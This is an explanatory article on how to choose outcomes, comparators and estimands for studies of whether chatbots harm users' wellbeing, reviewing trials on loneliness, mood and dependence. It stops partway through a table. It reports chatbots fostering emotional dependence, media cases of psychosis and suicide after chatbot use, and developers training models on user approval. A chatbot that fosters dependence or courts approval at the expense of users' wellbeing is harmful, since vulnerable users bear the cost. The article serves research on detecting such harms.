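# Choosing outcomes for studies of whether chatbots harm users' wellbeing

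## What an outcome is and how effects on wellbeing are expressed

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, first-year students reported less negative mood after chatting with a supportive bot than after writing a journal entry, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Two weeks later, the students who had chatted with the bot were no less lonely.

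These results do not conflict, because the researchers measured two things and the bot affected only one of them. An *outcome* is whatever a study measures in its participants to judge an effect (drug researchers often say *endpoint*). The choice of outcomes can decide whether a study finds that chatbots harm their users. This is probably part of why the evidence on companion chatbots, which take the role of a friend or partner, looks so muddled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists studies that link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence, studies in which chatbots reduce loneliness, and a study that found no measurable effect. It attributes the variation to differences between users, chatbots and patterns of use. Differences in what researchers chose to measure, and in what they compared it with, also help explain the variation.

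### The candidate outcomes

The candidates fall roughly into six types.

| Type of outcome | Everyday example | How often and how quickly it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Feeling flat after lunch and cheerful by four | Many times a day, within minutes |
| Questionnaire score (symptoms or wellbeing) | A higher total on a form about low mood, sleep and worry over the past fortnight | From one fortnight to the next |
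| Functioning | Missing two shifts, or dropping out of a weekly football game | Occasionally, over weeks or months |
| Dependence | Getting upset when the app is down, or chatting until three before an exam | Builds up from week to week |
| Signs in chat logs | A message about having no reason to go on | In any message, within one conversation |
| Clinical event | A night on a psychiatric ward | Never, for most people in a given year, but sometimes within days |

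The last column is approximate, and the evidence behind it is uneven. For dependence (distress without the chatbot, or use that continues although it causes problems), the evidence includes a trial. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that distress at separation from the AI rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week, and faster among people who used a relationship-seeking AI. The evidence on clinical events is mostly anecdotal. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from the media, with outcomes such as psychosis, hospital admission and suicide, which occurred between under 48 hours and months after first exposure. Journalists choose cases for their severity, so these cases show how soon such outcomes can follow first exposure, but not how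 often they do.

Chat logs do provide a denominator, the number of active users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 1,600 users, that would be two or three people. But logs contain only what somebody typed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points to compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can happen without any alarming messages.

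The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) similarly sorts outcomes into clinical events, symptoms, measures of function, and surrogates, which are quick or inexpensive measures used in place of the harm that matters. Mood straight after a chat is a good outcome for a study of immediate mood, but it becomes a surrogate when someone uses it to argue that the chatbot is good for people's lives.

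Some things that people call chatbot harms are not outcomes in this sense. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, counted 22 types of risk and harm in the conceptual literature and put them into five groups. One group covers failures in the chatbot's output, such as false statements and flattery, and another covers structural problems, such as weak privacy protection. These problems may well lead to harm, but they describe the product, and a study could document all of them without finding out how any user was doing.

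### An invented trial

A hypothetical trial of 3,200 adults randomly assigns half to talk to a companion chatbot every day for four weeks and half to carry on as usual. Usual behaviour is the *comparator*, and it may include some chatbot use because that group hasn't agreed to abstain. At the end, the investigators compare the two groups as assigned, whether or not people did as asked. The difference between the groups is the *effect of assignment*.

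In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others at the end of the first and second weeks.

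Before the trial starts, the investigators name a *primary outcome*, which will decide the main question. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, describes it as the outcome of greatest importance to the people with a stake in the result, and the one on which investigators should base the size of the trial. Other outcomes they name in advance are *secondary*. One reason to name a single primary outcome is that testing several raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect, and that the investigators test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual threshold and will report harm if any of them is significantly worse. They have about a 22% chance of reporting a harm that does not exist, compared with 2.5% if they test only one outcome. The FDA gives this calculation for false findings of benefit, but it is the same for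 harm.

An outcome needs a more specific definition than "loneliness" before anyone can measure it. CONSORT divides a full definition into five parts. For the invented trial, these might be the domain (loneliness), the measurement (total score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire), the metric for each person (the final score rather than the change since the start), the way of summarising a group (the mean rather than the share of people above some score) and the time point (day 28). Changing any one of these changes the outcome, even if it is still called "loneliness".

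The questionnaire in this example is the *instrument*. A hospital record or an interview could also be an instrument. An instrument has to be both valid and reliable, and it can be reliable without being valid.

*Validity* means that the scores track what the investigators want to measure. Suppose they ask users how much they enjoyed each chat, and the answers correlate at 0.1 with loneliness two weeks later, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Enjoyment then accounts for 1% of the variation in loneliness (0.1 squared). The question is nearly useless as a measure of loneliness, even if it measures enjoyment very well, and asking it more often will not make it useful for that purpose.

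*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If a questionnaire's scores have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from real differences and 20 from noise such as people misreading items or having a bad morning, its reliability is 0.80. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (the square root of 20), so a user whose score rises by four points may not have changed.

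### From scores to effects

A difference of two points means little to someone who does not know the scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD is 10 points, a two-point difference is 0.20 SD. These *SD units* let readers compare effects on a mood scale with effects on a loneliness scale. However, measurement noise increases the SD, which makes the same difference smaller in SD units. A perfectly reliable version of the questionnaire above would have had an SD of about 8.9 points, and the two-point difference would have been 0.22 SD.

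*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI intervention group scored 0.82 points (0.23 SD) higher on positive mood at week four and 0.33 SD higher at week six. Negative mood did not change, so "mood" covers at least two outcomes.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which would make 0.23 SD small. But Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn that these labels depend on the field and above all on the comparator. In health professions education, interventions show much larger effects when compared with no intervention than when compared with another active one, where 0.1 to 0.3 SD is typical. They also cite a finding that people tend to notice a change of about half an SD on many questionnaires about their own health. A difference of 0.10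 SD is well below that. It would move the person in the middle of the group from scoring higher than 50% of the comparison group to scoring higher than 54%.

A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty in a trial's estimate. With 1,600 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 SD either side of the estimate, so an observed worsening of 0.10 SD would have an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. If investigators repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. This is different from saying that there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between 0.03 and 0.17. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people read statistics, found this sort of misreading to be common even among people with advanced training.

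*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect a difference of a given size if that difference really exists. The convention is 80%, together with a two-sided 5% test, which means that a chatbot with no effect would still produce a "significant" difference, in one direction or the other, in at most one trial in twenty. For two equal groups the number of people needed is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / d²

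where d is the true difference in SD units. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power; *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives both values. For a difference of 0.10 SD the formula yields 1,568 people per group, so the invented trial, with its 1,600, can detect about 0.10 SD. Because d enters as a square, small effects get expensive quickly. A difference of 0.50 SD takes 63 people per group and 0.20 takes 392, while 0.05 would take 6,272. Dropouts matter less than one might fear: if a fifth of the participants vanish, the detectable difference goes from 0.10 to 0.11 SD (assuming that the people who vanish are not the ones doing badly, which for a study of harm is quite an assumption).

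Power is also why "no significant effect" needs careful reading. As the FDA guidance notes, a trial may fail to find a difference simply because it is too small. The confidence interval is more informative. If the invented trial estimated an effect of exactly zero, its interval would still include an average harm of up to 0.07 SD. With 100 people per group, roughly the size of the student trial, the interval would include a harm of up to 0.28 SD.

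Some outcomes either happen or don't, and their effects are naturally expressed as numbers of people. Suppose 5% of the comparison group (80 people) and 6% of the chatbot group (96) end the month with a score that suggests depression. The difference in risk is one percentage point. The *number needed to harm* is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, so for every hundred people assigned to the chatbot, one more ends the month with such a score. This figure may make the effect seem more certain than it is. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points, so the results would also fit a chatbot that harmed nobody.

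### Harm, no benefit and lost opportunity

People in a study's chatbot group may end the month lonelier than they began for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as the time of year. Psychotherapy researchers have faced this problem for decades. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, report that 3% to 10% of therapy clients get worse during treatment, and some of them would have got worse anyway. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* therefore defines harm as a lasting deterioration caused by the treatment. It is probably impossible to establish the cause for a single patient. Comparing two randomised groups can show whether the treatment caused harm across a group, because other causes, such as a bad winter or a lost job, should affect both groups about equally.

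*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a person can be harmed without getting worse. For example, if loneliness falls by 0.2 SD over the month in the usual-behaviour group but stays the same in the chatbot group, the chatbot has done harm, even though a before-and-after chart of its users would show no change. This definition seems better for a randomised trial, because a trial estimates the difference between groups.

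*No benefit* means the groups end up about the same. Knox and colleagues explicitly do not count it as harm, and neither does the therapy literature. *How Does Therapy Harm?* reports that roughly 40–60% of patients do not reach a recovery criterion, while 5–8% finish in worse mental health than they started. Counting every non-recovery as harm would make therapy look many times more dangerous than it is.

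*Lost opportunity* means that something else would have helped more. In the student trial, the bot did no better than a one-sentence journal, while texting a fellow student every day cut loneliness by around nine percent (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). UBC correctly adds that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful, since nobody took a texting partner away from the students with the bot. If a chatbot does displace time with friends, the loss is an actual harm. The invented trial can detect this because people in its comparison group keep seeing the friends they would have seen anyway.

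The distinction between harm and failure to benefit blurs when the comparator is a better-designed chatbot, as Knox and colleagues allow. A user who merely missed out on the better design's benefits is then "worse off" than they would have been, so failure to benefit counts as harm. The word "overall" also requires a judgement: if mood improves, loneliness stays the same and sleep gets worse, somebody has to decide how to combine these changes, because no instrument can settle that. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue against letting gains in one part of life hide serious losses in another, which is a reason to report the outcomes separately before combining them.

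### A small average and a few people in trouble

Every effect given in SD units so far has been an average, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose that 16 of the 1,600 chatbot users (1%) get worse by two SDs, which for many of them would mean serious illness, and that the chatbot has no effect on the rest. The group average worsens by 0.02 SD, the same as if every user felt 0.02 SD worse, which nobody would notice. The invented trial would probably miss either effect, since it needs a difference of about 0.10 SD. If the other 1,584 users each improved by 0.05 SD, the average would show a slight benefit.

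This is a realistic concern for chatbots. Morrin and colleagues describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that small subgroups may bear harms that random evaluation rarely detects. A tiny average shift can also matter if a very large number of people use the product, but the two problems require different evidence. A large enough trial will detect the small shift. To find the 16 people, investigators have to define "much worse" beforehand and count the individuals in both groups who became much worse. According to CONSORT, randomised trials usually have too little power and too short a follow-up to estimate harms adequately. Investigators often don't look hard for harms, either. In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*,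 a review of digital self-help for young people, only 32.4% of the studies described how they had assessed adverse events.

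## Stating the question before choosing a measure

"Do chatbots harm wellbeing?" is too vague for a trial to answer. Even after investigators choose a loneliness questionnaire and the day they will give it, they still have to decide which users they mean, what those people use the chatbot for, and what they would be doing without it. A usable question specifies five things: the users, the use, the comparison, the time period, and the outcome, including how it will be summarised.

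Clinical trialists call a question specified like this an *estimand*, meaning the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The standard guideline is E9(R1), from ICH (2020), the council through which drug regulators and companies agree on rules for trials. An estimand compares outcomes "in the same patients under different treatment conditions", according to the ICH training materials quoted in *Estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials E9(R1)*. Nobody can observe this directly, because a person can't spend the same month both with a chatbot and without one. Randomisation lets researchers estimate the difference for groups, because the comparison group shows roughly how the chatbot group would have fared without a chatbot.

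ICH's own list has the treatment conditions, the population, the variable and the summary measure. For chatbots it helps to split the treatment conditions into use and comparator, and to state the period separately, since all three are easy to leave vague. For the invented trial, the parts are:

| Part | In the invented trial | A change that would make it a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults willing to join a trial of a companion chatbot | Teenagers in treatment for depression |
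| Use | An instruction to talk to the companion every day | Using an assistant to write emails |
| Comparator | Carrying on as usual, perhaps with some chatbot use | Giving up chatbots altogether |
| Period | Four weeks | A year |
| Outcome and summary | Loneliness score on day 28; difference between group means | Share of people whose loneliness rose by two SDs |

The trial estimates how much the mean loneliness of such adults on day 28 would differ if investigators told all of them to talk to the companion daily, rather than telling all of them to carry on as usual.

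### When people do not do as asked

Over four weeks, some people in the chatbot group will lose interest, some in the comparison group will download a companion app, and a few in either group will start therapy. ICH call such things *intercurrent events*. An estimand has to include a rule for them, and ECRIN, a European clinical research network, names five strategies. They treat somebody who stops chatting on day 10 quite differently:

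| Strategy | What the investigators do | The question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the person's day-28 score anyway | What does an instruction to chat daily do? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the day-28 score the person would have had after carrying on | What would happen if everybody kept chatting? |
| Composite | Count stopping as a bad outcome in itself | How many people get lonelier or give up? |
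| While on treatment | Use the last score before the person stopped | How lonely are people for as long as they chat? |
| Principal stratum | Compare only people who would keep chatting if told to | What does chatting do to those who stick with it? |

Some of these strategies are awkward in a study of harm. If people quit because the chatbot upsets them, a while-on-treatment analysis leaves out what happens to them afterwards. The composite strategy makes sense for those people but not for someone who quit out of boredom. The principal stratum strategy is appealing, but investigators can't tell which members of the comparison group would have kept using the chatbot, since nobody asked them to use it.

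The invented trial follows the treatment policy strategy, which estimates the effect of assignment. According to EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), some people think this strategy also covers events that nobody listed in advance. That would be useful in a chatbot trial, because a company can change the underlying model during the trial.

The effect of assignment is diluted when people don't chat as assigned. Suppose daily chatting makes people lonelier by 0.10 SD, but a quarter of the chatbot group stop almost at once and 15% of the comparison group take up daily chatting on their own. The share of daily chatters is then 75% in one group and 15% in the other, and the effect of assignment shrinks to 0.06 SD (0.10 × 0.60). Detecting that would take 4,356 people per group instead of 1,568. Dilution makes a benefit harder to establish in a drug trial, but it makes the product look safer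 in a trial of harm. Investigators should therefore report how much each group chatted and also estimate the effect of chatting itself. Dividing 0.06 by 0.60 recovers the 0.10, provided that assignment affects loneliness only by changing whether people chat.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A widely reported trial shows how much depends on these choices. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT Media Lab said the aim was to learn how platform features and types of usage affect users. The final sample was 981 people with a mean age of about 40, and roughly half were women. Nearly half of the sample already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, while 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

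The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three modes with three types of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice that was more professional, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. In open-ended conversations, people talked about whatever they liked. In personal conversations they got a daily prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and in non-personal ones they got prompts on subjects like how historical events shaped technology.

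Participants reported all four outcomes in questionnaires. The table gives the scales, starting values and main coefficients from the March 2025 version. A dash means the main text gives no figure.

| Outcome (scale) | Starting mean (SD) | More daily time | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 (0.77) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
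| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 | – | +0.03 (not significant) | – |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 (0.73) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 (0.35) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

(Fang and colleagues give the last scale as 1–4 in another passage.) The study took its starting values for dependence and problematic use after the first week of chatting, presumably because people can't rate their dependence on something they haven't used yet. Any dependence that developed in that week is therefore included in the starting values, and the analysis can't attribute it to a condition.

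In March, Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed better than text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, although the advantages faded among people who chatted for longer. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. All these differences were small. If the coefficients are in scale points, the neutral voice's advantage in loneliness is about 0.05 SD, half the smallest difference the invented trial could detect.

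The October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, has a different main result. Fang and colleagues now report no significant effects of the experimental conditions, even though the conversations differed between conditions. They also report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice chatbots reduce loneliness is relying on a result that the researchers no longer report.

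The revised result does not show that voice and text are equivalent. With about 327 people per mode, a plain comparison of final scores has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.22 SD. Because starting scores predicted final scores well here, adjusting for them might lower that to about 0.10 SD. The trial is therefore decent evidence against large differences between the modes, but it provides little evidence about very small ones.

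### Why adjusting for later use misleads

In the March analysis, Fang and colleagues compared the modes while adjusting for the time each person spent chatting per day, which was an obvious weak point. Adjusting for things that were fixed before the assignment, such as age or starting loneliness, is harmless and often useful. But the assignment affected daily chatting time, which averaged 4.35 minutes by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

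An adjusted comparison is between text users and voice users who chatted for the same length of time. If longer chats make people lonelier, and an engaging voice keeps them talking, then the extra loneliness is part of what the voice does to them, and the adjustment removes it. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In a linear model, the unadjusted difference between two randomised groups is approximately

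adjusted difference + (difference in minutes × coefficient per minute)

If the March coefficients are in scale points per minute, the extra 1.81 minutes that users of the engaging voice chatted add about 0.05 (1.81 × 0.03) to the difference in loneliness. This changes the voice's adjusted advantage of −0.03 to a slight unadjusted disadvantage of about +0.02. The same calculation changes the neutral voice's difference in loneliness from −0.04 to roughly zero, and the engaging voice's difference in emotional dependence from −0.11 to about +0.07. These estimates depend on rounded coefficients and the assumption about units, but they are consistent with a revision in which the conditions have no significant effects on loneliness.

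Adjusting for chat length can also create a difference where none exists, even if chat length has no effect on loneliness. Suppose everyone starts the month with a loneliness score of 2.2, and using text or voice makes no difference to it. Half of each group has a bad month (a break-up, say) and ends it at 2.6, and the other half ends it at 1.8. In the text group, people having a bad month chat for six minutes a day and the others for three. Voice is more fun, so everyone in the voice group chats for six. Both groups finish with a mean of 2.2, which correctly shows no effect. But among people who chat for six minutes, text users average 2.6 and voice users 2.2, so voice appears to cut loneliness by 0.4 points.

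This happens because six minutes of chatting is a sign of a bad month in the text group but not a sign of anything in the voice group. Adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't help, since everyone started at 2.2. It is safest to compare the groups as randomised and report time spent chatting as a separate result.

### Association with use and effect of use

The finding that remained after the revision was that heavier users did worse. When the March version came out, Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Cathy Mengying Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. She was right to be cautious, because usage time was not randomised. Everyone had the same five-minute minimum, but people chose how long to use the chatbot, and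 their averages ranged from about one minute a day to almost 28.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argue that distress probably led people to chat more, rather than the other way round. They illustrate this with an imaginary heavy user, Jonny, whose total loneliness score falls from 32 to 22, a large improvement that still leaves him lonelier than most participants. They say a model of final scores would link his heavy use with his high final score without showing that he had improved.

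This example doesn't really work, because the model also included starting scores. On the trial's scale, Jonny goes from 4.0 to 2.75. With the reported coefficient of 0.88 for starting loneliness, someone who began at 4.0 would be expected to end at around 3.8. Jonny did about a point better than that, so in this model he would count as evidence that heavy use *helps*. Analysing changes in scores, as Ophir and colleagues recommend, wouldn't solve the problem either. People with extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average, so if lonelier people chat more, heavy use could look beneficial even if it had no effect.

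Their broader objection stands, though, for at least two reasons. First, questionnaires are noisy. Suppose that heavy users are truly 0.5 SD lonelier at the start, that chatting has no effect, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. Adjusting for starting scores removes only about 80% of the gap, and the remaining 0.10 SD looks like harm from heavy use. Second, people's circumstances change during the trial. Someone who loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, and no measurement from before the trial can account for that.

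Longer surveys help establish the order of events. PsyPost describes a 12-month survey of 2,149 adults in four countries, in which lonelier people later turned to chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more for social purposes later became lonelier. The influence may well run both ways, but a survey can't rule out a third factor, such as a slowly failing marriage, that could produce the same pattern. To learn what an extra half-hour of chatbot use a day does, investigators would have to assign it at random, as Ophir and colleagues also recommend.

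None of this means heavy use is safe. Ophir and colleagues acknowledge that four weeks at about five minutes a day is too little to reveal ingrained dependence, and that vulnerable people may respond differently. An association with heavy use can also help a company find users in trouble, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

### What the missing group rules out

All 981 people in the trial used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people, as the companion log analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also reports. Ophir and colleagues think the fall in loneliness should be the main takeaway. The evidence is too weak for that because, as Fang and colleagues note, without a group that didn't use a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes. Ophir and colleagues rightly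 don't accept the link between heavy use and worse outcomes as evidence of harm, but they accept the fall in loneliness as evidence of benefit, even though neither finding comes from a randomised comparison.

Without a group that didn't use ChatGPT, the trial also couldn't detect harm common to all its conditions. If every version of ChatGPT in the trial had raised loneliness by 0.2 SD, the nine groups would still have ended with similar loneliness scores. "No significant effects of the conditions" therefore means that the researchers found no clear differences between ways of using ChatGPT. It doesn't show that ChatGPT has no effect on its users.

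### What each comparator can answer

Choosing a comparator largely amounts to choosing which claim the study will be able to support.

| Comparator | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Would current users be better off without it? | Whether starting harms people who have never used one |
| Usual behaviour | What does adding a chatbot to normal life do? | The effect compared with complete abstinence |
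| Another chatbot | Which design is better for users? | Whether either is better than nothing |
| Another topic | Does it matter what people talk about? | Whether it matters that they talk to a chatbot at all |
| Another activity | Does the conversation matter, beyond the time it takes? | Whether both activities help, or both harm |
| A human partner | Can the chatbot stand in for a person? | Whether users end up worse off than they would have been |

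The clearest example of a no-use comparison is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely (coefficient −0.10, 95% interval about −0.19 to −0.01) and spent more time with other people. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they had turned to people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. The MIT and OpenAI trial could not have detected this effect.

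The study still tests only the effect of giving up a familiar tool, which is not the reverse of starting to use one. Participants also knew that they had given it up, which may have changed how they answered. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people went back to AI (−0.16). This is a little odd if current use causes the harm, because one would then expect loneliness to return along with the AI. Perhaps people had got into the habit of asking colleagues for help.

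A usual-behaviour group, like the one in the invented trial and in a French trial discussed under daily functioning, is closer to the decision a new user faces. But as more people use chatbots anyway, the groups differ less, so a trial in 2026 may find a smaller effect than an identical trial in 2023 even if the chatbot is just as harmful.

When a study compares conversation topics, the reference condition should exclude the topic being tested. Ophir and colleagues object that Fang and colleagues used open-ended conversation as the reference, because people in that condition could also talk about personal matters. Ophir and colleagues would have preferred the non-personal condition as a kind of placebo. They reject a waiting list because it can't separate the effect of personal conversation from the effect of using a chatbot at all. They are right if the investigators want to study personal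 conversation, but a study of whether the chatbot does any harm needs a comparison group that doesn't use it.

The topic also seems to matter more for some outcomes than for others. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same 28-day trial to study whom people would rather talk to about personal issues. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal. This comparison is randomised where the researchers assigned the personal topic, but it has the same weakness as the comparison of heavy and light users where people brought up personal matters themselves in open-ended chats.

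Giving the comparison group another activity addresses the objection that any daily task might change people's mood or routine. The companion trial did this with word games, in a sample of 183 people. In a simple comparison of scores, a trial of that size has 80% power only for differences of about 0.41 SD or more. Its finding of no significant difference in social health therefore doesn't rule out effects several times larger than those Fang and colleagues reported.

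When a study compares a chatbot with a human partner, the answer may depend on which users it recruits. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. A trial that recruits through a companion app would include many such people, and could find the chatbot better than a human listener when a trial in the general population would not.

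## Self-reported mood and satisfaction with the conversation

The quickest way to find out how a chat affects someone is to ask how they feel as soon as it ends. Researchers call these answers *momentary outcomes* because they describe how a person feels at that moment rather than over the past two weeks.

Many studies have participants rate their mood once before the chat and once after. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 60 adults at a university discussed a recent source of stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks. Before and after each chat, they rated how pleasant, how agitated and how in control they felt. They also filled in a ten-item stress questionnaire after every fourth session, so researchers can check whether relief after single chats goes along with less stress over the month.

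In a daily diary study, participants report once a day, whether or not they have chatted. Researchers can learn more by prompting them by phone at random times to report their mood wherever they are, such as on the bus or at work. Psychologists call repeated questioning in daily life *ecological momentary assessment*, but studies under that name don't always use random times. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the term for a study of 102 people who chatted with role-play companions. Their mood questions appeared at the day's first login, after five minutes of chatting and after another five. The 2,142 ratings therefore don't measure how people felt during the rest of the day.

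The timing of mood ratings matters because moods pass. Suppose a morning chat improves mood by 0.30 SD, and the improvement halves every hour. A rating straight after the chat will accurately measure the immediate effect, 0.30 SD. Ratings at random times over a 16-hour day will measure the effect on the person's day as a whole, an average improvement of about 0.03 SD.

Momentary ratings are popular because they take seconds, cost almost nothing and don't require people to remember how they felt days ago. Asking often also makes a trial more sensitive. Suppose half the variation in single mood ratings comes from lasting differences between people and half from passing ups and downs. Averaging 28 daily ratings cancels out most of the ups and downs, so the number of people needed per group to detect a difference of 0.10 SD drops from 1,568 with a single rating to about 812, provided that the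 chatbot shifts mood equally on all 28 days.

### Mood and approval of the chatbot

Researchers often also ask participants how pleasant, helpful or caring the chatbot was. These questions are about the product, and people can approve of a product that does little for their mood.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured both in one experiment. They had 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three bots, all built on GPT-4: a caring companion called Jessie, an assistant that helped without emotional responses, or a restricted bot that did only grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic. People rated their own loneliness before and after. Afterwards they also rated the bot's performance and how far it had made them feel heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The differences between groups, in SD units, were:

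| Comparison | Feeling heard | Bot's performance | Fall in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion over restricted bot | 2.75 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| Companion over assistant | 1.93 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Assistant over restricted bot | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The companion's lead over the assistant was about five times as large for feeling heard as for loneliness, so using feeling heard as a proxy for loneliness would badly overestimate the benefit. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that feeling heard explains much of the fall in loneliness. They may be right, but people gave both ratings in the same sitting, and someone who enjoyed the chat may have answered all the questions favourably. Because the experiment randomised only which bot people used, it also doesn't establish that feeling heard reduced their loneliness.

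Approval doesn't reliably predict what people choose, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found. Ratings also depend on what people believe about the writer. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people who suspected that AI had helped with a human's reply found the reply less supportive. Developers can raise approval more directly than any other outcome, since they can train models on it.

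The tone of users' messages can differ from their self-reported mood. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a randomised pilot study of mindfulness training, included a chatbot that drew on an established therapy. Over about a month, the average tone of its users' messages, as scored by software, improved on every day with data, while their average self-reported mood improved on only 65.5% of days. The researchers could not score tone for the group that used an ordinary website, because those people had no conversations.

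### The University of British Columbia trial

The trial of first-year students shows that mood and loneliness can diverge. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, UBC reports. One group texted a first-year student they didn't know, another chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to "listen actively and show empathy", according to 404 Media. Students in the first two groups sent eight to ten messages a day. All the students completed a short survey every day, and the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

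The table combines results from UBC, 404 Media and Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter BrainPost.

| Outcome | Fellow student | Chatbot | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood | Lower than with the journal | Lower than with the journal | Reference |
| Positive mood | Improved | No such improvement | Reference |
| Loneliness on day 15 | Down about 9% | Down about 2% | Down about 2% |
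| Empathy in the partner's messages | Less | More | No partner |
| Keeping it up after the study | Most likely | Less likely | Least likely |

The chatbot did about as well as the human partner on negative mood and about as well as the journal on loneliness. Grading the transcripts for empathy would have put the chatbot first.

The accounts differ on when negative mood was lower. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and UBC both report the improvement immediately after texting, whereas Metko reports it at the end of the study. A difference that lasted to the end would be more impressive than a temporary one.

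Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did express far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Another explanation is that a fellow student can also invite you to a study group. Both are plausible, but the trial didn't test them separately.

The student pairs in the study met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, so that meeting may explain part of their advantage. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with, and Dunn thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. The chatbot and journal groups had similar results, but with only about 99 students per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

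### What "reduces loneliness" means

De Freitas and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In one of their experiments, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness just before and just after. The ratings used three questions from the same UCLA scale, reworded to ask about the present moment, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
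|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
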